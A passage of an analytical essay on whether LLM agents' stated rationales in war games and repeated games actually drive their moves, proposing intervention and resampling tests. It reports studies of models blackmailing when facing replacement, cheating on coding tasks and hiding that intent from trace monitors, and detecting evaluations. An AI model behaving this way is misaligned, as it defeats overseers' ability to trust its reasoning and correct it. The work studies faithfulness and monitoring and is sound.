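The coding behind these counts is doubtful for the reasons given earlier, but even if it were sound, the counts would be weak evidence that the stated reasons influenced the moves. The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The last row has the same 10% probability of ending, but its gap is about forty times as large. If thinking about a long future made Gemini cooperate, it's hard to see why it would do so mainly when a random player was present. The 13.64% also represents only three cooperative moves in 22.

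#### How the match history could produce the gap

Gemini's moves depended heavily on the previous round. In the tournament with the reintroduced random player, it cooperated 99.1% of the time after mutual cooperation. It cooperated 11.0% of the time after the opponent alone had defected, 18.8% after Gemini alone had defected, and 6.5% after mutual defection.

Now suppose that mentioning the horizon has no effect at all. Gemini cooperates 99% of the time after mutual cooperation and 10% of the time after any other round. When a match is going well, it tends to write about the future, and when a match has gone badly, it tends to write about the opponent's defections. Say that mutual cooperation came before 94% of the rationales that mention the horizon, but before only one of the 22 that don't. The expected rates of cooperation are then

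with the horizon: 0.94 × 99% + 0.06 × 10% ≈ 94%

without it: (1 × 99% + 21 × 10%) / 22 ≈ 14%.

These are almost exactly the published figures. The 94% and the one in 22 are invented, so this shows only that match history could produce an 80-point gap even if the text had no effect, not that it did so in the tournament. The released data should allow a direct check, by comparing only rationales that follow the same kind of round.

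The 25% row may have a different common cause. Its label suggests it combines two tournaments, one with an older Gemini model that cooperated in 47.3% of its moves and one with a newer model that cooperated in 76.8%. If the older model mentioned the horizon more often, the row would show less cooperation when the horizon was mentioned than when it wasn't. The direction of this gap also fits Payne and Alloui-Cros's account, because a shorter future is a reason to defect.

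#### First moves and retaliation

The evidence on opponent modelling has a similar problem. Across the tournaments, OpenAI's player cooperated on every move whose coded rationale didn't model the opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that cooperation is its default and that thinking about the opponent weakens it. On the first move of a match, however, the player has no opponent behaviour to interpret. If it usually opened by cooperating, first moves alone would create much of this pattern.

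First moves may also explain a result that the researchers present as strategic thinking. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini left out opponent modelling in 103 of 147 rationales, or 70%. The researchers argue that a player should care less about its opponent when the match will soon be over. But such matches last 1.33 rounds on average, so about 75% of moves are first moves. Gemini may have left the opponent out because the opponent had not yet made a move to discuss.

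In one comparison, the decision to retaliate may have determined how the rationale was coded. After a defection, OpenAI's player retaliated in 76.2% of the cases where its rationale modelled the opponent, and never where it didn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence that modelling matters. But it is hard to justify retaliation without discussing what the opponent did, and that would probably be coded as modelling, especially under a lenient reading of the code. A player that had already decided to retaliate would therefore produce the same correlation. The sample is also small, since only about 23 of the 149 rationales after a defection lacked opponent modelling.

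#### A revealing mistake

The study's best evidence on this question is an arithmetic error. Among the 146 rationales in the 75% tournament that mention the horizon, Gemini cooperated once. In that rationale, it put the expected length of the match at four rounds. The correct figure is 1/0.75, or 1.33, and four would be right if the chance of ending were 25%. Gemini then argued that building trust was worthwhile in a match of several rounds.

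The model stated an unusual belief just before making an unusual move, as one would expect if the calculation guided the decision. Match history can't explain the move, because it was a first move. Payne and Alloui-Cros reasonably take this as a sign that the reasoning mattered. But this is one case, and a model already inclined to cooperate might have produced a number that suited cooperation. A researcher could test this by correcting the four to 1.33, leaving everything before it unchanged, and having the model continue from that point a hundred times.

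### Tests that intervene

That experiment is an *intervention*. The researcher changes one thing and checks whether the action changes, which separates the effect of a text from the effect of the rest of the prompt.

#### Planting a hint

To test for omission, a researcher can add an influence and check whether the rationales mention it. Suppose the engine replays turn 6 a hundred times unchanged and a hundred times with an extra line in the prompt: "Your general staff favours sending two brigades." Varn sends the brigades in 30 of the unchanged replays and 70 of those with the extra line. Leaving chance variation aside, the line changed at least 40 decisions. If only seven of the 70 rationales mention the general staff, then at least 33 omit an influence that changed the decision.

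Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in the reasoning trace 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A reasoning trace can therefore omit something that influenced the answer, even though the model writes the trace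 before answering.

These low figures come from hints that a model can use without working anything out. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR repeated the experiment with hints that took a long calculation to decode. The models then almost always wrote out the decoding, because they couldn't use the hint without it. Traces also help with detecting cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the trace and 60% when it could see only the actions.

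A trace is most trustworthy when the decision takes many steps, for example when Varn has to work out whether it can hold enough valleys by turn 10. Many decisions in crisis games need no working out, such as picking an option from a ladder because the general staff likes it, so their traces are less trustworthy.

#### Deleting, altering and swapping the reasoning

To test whether a rationale was invented, the researcher changes it and leaves the prompt alone. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, or replaced it with meaningless filler, and found that the effect on the final answer differed greatly from task to task. The grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues suggests that the later part of a trace may not affect the model's answer in an ordinary run but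 can still influence it if someone rewrites that part.

Payne's design suits this test because the engine already carries the reflection from one phase to the next. A researcher could have Claude write 50 reflections for the same turn, then run the decision phase many times with each one. If Claude's choices depend on which reflection it receives, the reflections influence the decision. If it chooses 850 about equally often after all of them, the decision came from something they share, such as the scenario. The researcher could also delete single claims from a reflection, such as the judgement that the opponent is bluffing.

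Such results can have more than one explanation. Deleting an argument may not change the decision because the model can work the argument out again from the prompt. A sentence may also have less effect on a model if it doesn't resemble the model's own writing. Swapping a reflection can change an action for a reason unrelated to the reflection's argument. For example, an essay about fear may make an attack more likely because its vocabulary is aggressive, and fear would then be the wrong explanation.

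#### Resampling

Resampling avoids text that the model wouldn't have written. The researcher has the model continue a trace many times from just before a sentence, then many times from just after it. The difference between the two sets of resulting actions measures how much the sentence affected the model's actions.

In Varn's trace, for instance, the agent might send the brigades in 52 of 100 continuations that start just before the sentence "Exercises could be cover for an attack", and in 55 of 100 that start just after it. If "Territory counts at turn 10" raised the number from 55 to 90, the deadline would explain the decision better than the exercises, even if the agent wrote more about the exercises.

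Paul Bogdan and colleagues used this approach in *Thought Anchors* (2025) to find the sentences that most affect a model's answer. Uzay Macar and colleagues then applied it in *Thought Branches* (2025) to simulated office scenarios in which a model that faces replacement may resort to blackmail. The models often wrote about self-preservation before blackmailing someone, but resampling those sentences had little effect on whether they resorted to blackmail. A researcher who counted reasons in the traces would have named self-preservation as a leading motive, although it seems to have contributed little.

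The method requires a model that can continue from a partly written trace. This is simple with an open-weight model, but providers that return only summaries don't allow it. This problem doesn't arise with text that an engine passes between phases, as in Payne's tournament.

### What a model's internal states reveal about its beliefs

With open-weight models, researchers can also compare a model's statements with information in its internal states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. The models played repeated two-player games, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to bluff.

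The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts a hidden fact from the model's internal states, such as how often an opponent plays each move or which card the opponent holds. They used the states from just before the model chose its action. They also asked the model about the same fact directly. The probe was more accurate than the model's answer in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they had to use a different and cruder way of reading the internal states.

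To test whether the probe, rather than the model, had inferred the fact, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw information in the prompt. Its accuracy stayed near chance for facts that take real inference, such as the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of the inference. For the opponent's mix of moves, the formula was nearly as accurate as the probe, which suggests that the internal states held little more than a running tally.

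An agent's statement about its opponent may therefore be a poor guide to the information the agent has, and an even poorer guide to the information it uses. In the repeated games, choosing the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. When the researchers pushed the internal states towards a different belief about the opponent, the model's choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In the poker game, gpt-oss-20b's choices did so at about the chance rate. A weak response could mean that the model uses its beliefs poorly, or that the probe captured only part of what guides the choice.

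Sobotka and colleagues made the opponent's type progressively harder to infer. The larger models chose the best reply most often in the hardest version, where the probe could barely recover the type. They suggest that the models may have acted directly on the past moves and the payoffs, without forming a view of the type. If an agent that chose this way explained its move by naming the opponent's strategy, the explanation would sound intelligent but would not report what produced the move.

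The researchers also found that the models favoured the action labelled "A", an influence that hardly any rationale would mention. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. When the researchers rearranged the labels, the preference followed the letter, not the position in the list. Simulation designers could test for this kind of omission by swapping the action labels between runs and checking whether the actions change while the rationales continue to discuss strategy.

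Some of the findings support the idea that written reasoning affects decisions. When the researchers wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, it affected the models' choices more than the internal belief alone had, but it didn't consistently improve the payoffs. Text that an engine feeds into a decision phase can therefore have a substantial effect on what a model chooses.

The main prompts asked only for an action, so the study didn't test rationales written before a move. The gap between beliefs and actions is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

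### Simulated consumers who repeat the advertisement

Researchers who use agents to stand in for people also need to know whether the agents give the reasons people would give. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, tested this with sunscreen. They showed 94 Indian women descriptions of three products, and the women rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each one and explained why. Models then sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and suitability for Indian skin. Each reason could count for the product, against it or not at all.

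The women's reasons helped to predict their ratings. A statistical model using only their background, their sunscreen habits and the product had an average error of 0.863 points, and adding the reasons reduced the error to 0.625. This doesn't show that the reasons caused the ratings, because the women wrote them after giving the rating, and someone who has just given a product a 2 will naturally list objections. Pandey and Jajoo say that they don't estimate causal effects.

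They then had a language model predict each woman's reasons from the same background information, without seeing her explanation or her rating. On 30 cases chosen for their difficulty, they fed different sets of reasons into the statistical model:

| Reasons supplied | Average error in the predicted rating |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Those of a randomly chosen woman and product | 1.853 |
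| Those predicted by the language model | 2.276 |

Predictions based on the language model's reasons were less accurate than predictions made with no reasons or with someone else's reasons. They were also less accurate than guessing 3 every time, which can never miss by more than 2 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

Pandey and Jajoo trace the failure mainly to "concept echoing", in which the model repeats the selling points in the product description. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin. A simulated account might list the same ingredients as a reason to buy, because the description presents them favourably. The model also listed too many reasons. It found 62.5% of the reasons the women gave, but only 21% of the reasons it listed were correct.

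The model in this experiment was predicting another person's reasons, not explaining its own choice, so the experiment doesn't measure faithfulness. But it does show how easily a model can build a plausible rationale from the wording of its prompt. In a war game whose scenario warns of a cascade of defections, an agent can likewise cite the cascade whether or not the warning affected its move. Replaying the turn without the warning would show whether it did.

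### Tests, training and the expected reader

An agent may also write with a reader in mind even when the prompt promises that nobody will read the text, because it may not believe the promise or the rest of the scenario. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

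A crisis between State Alpha and State Beta, with a numbered deadline and a menu of 30 options, is much easier to recognise as an exercise than many of those transcripts. An agent that recognises it might launch missiles freely because nobody can die, or hold back because it expects an evaluator to disapprove. If it writes neither thought down, the rationale omits a consideration that may have decided the action. A researcher can search the traces for remarks about testing, but finding none doesn't show that the agent believed the war was real. Comparing more and less realistic versions of the same scenario gives better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the agent mentioning its suspicion.

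Training can have a more lasting effect on stated reasons. Developers reward models for answers that people or other models approve of, so a model can learn which reasons sound acceptable without any change in what drives its choices. For example, when Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing in its reasoning traces about its intention to cheat, it stopped mentioning the intention but often kept cheating. The monitor then caught less of the cheating.

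GPT-5.2's language of restraint in the nuclear tournament could have resulted from similar pressure, or it could have sincerely guided its choices. Payne argues that the model's trained preferences were real constraints and not just rhetoric, because it never chose the top step of the ladder, even when it faced defeat. That is fair evidence that something limited how far it escalated, but not that concern for civilians did. No two options on the ladder differ only in whether they spare cities, so GPT-5.2 could promise to avoid population centres without giving anything up. In another game, it chose the final nuclear warning, which is described on the ladder as preparation for a strategic strike.

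A new version of the game could test the promise by offering two strikes that differ only in that one spares cities and gains less territory. If GPT-5.2 chose that strike, the choice would be some evidence for its stated concern. The researcher could also vary who the agent is told will read its rationale, naming its own generals in some replays and a safety auditor in others. If the agent wrote more about civilians for the auditor but chose the same strikes, the auditor would be the reason for the added sentences.
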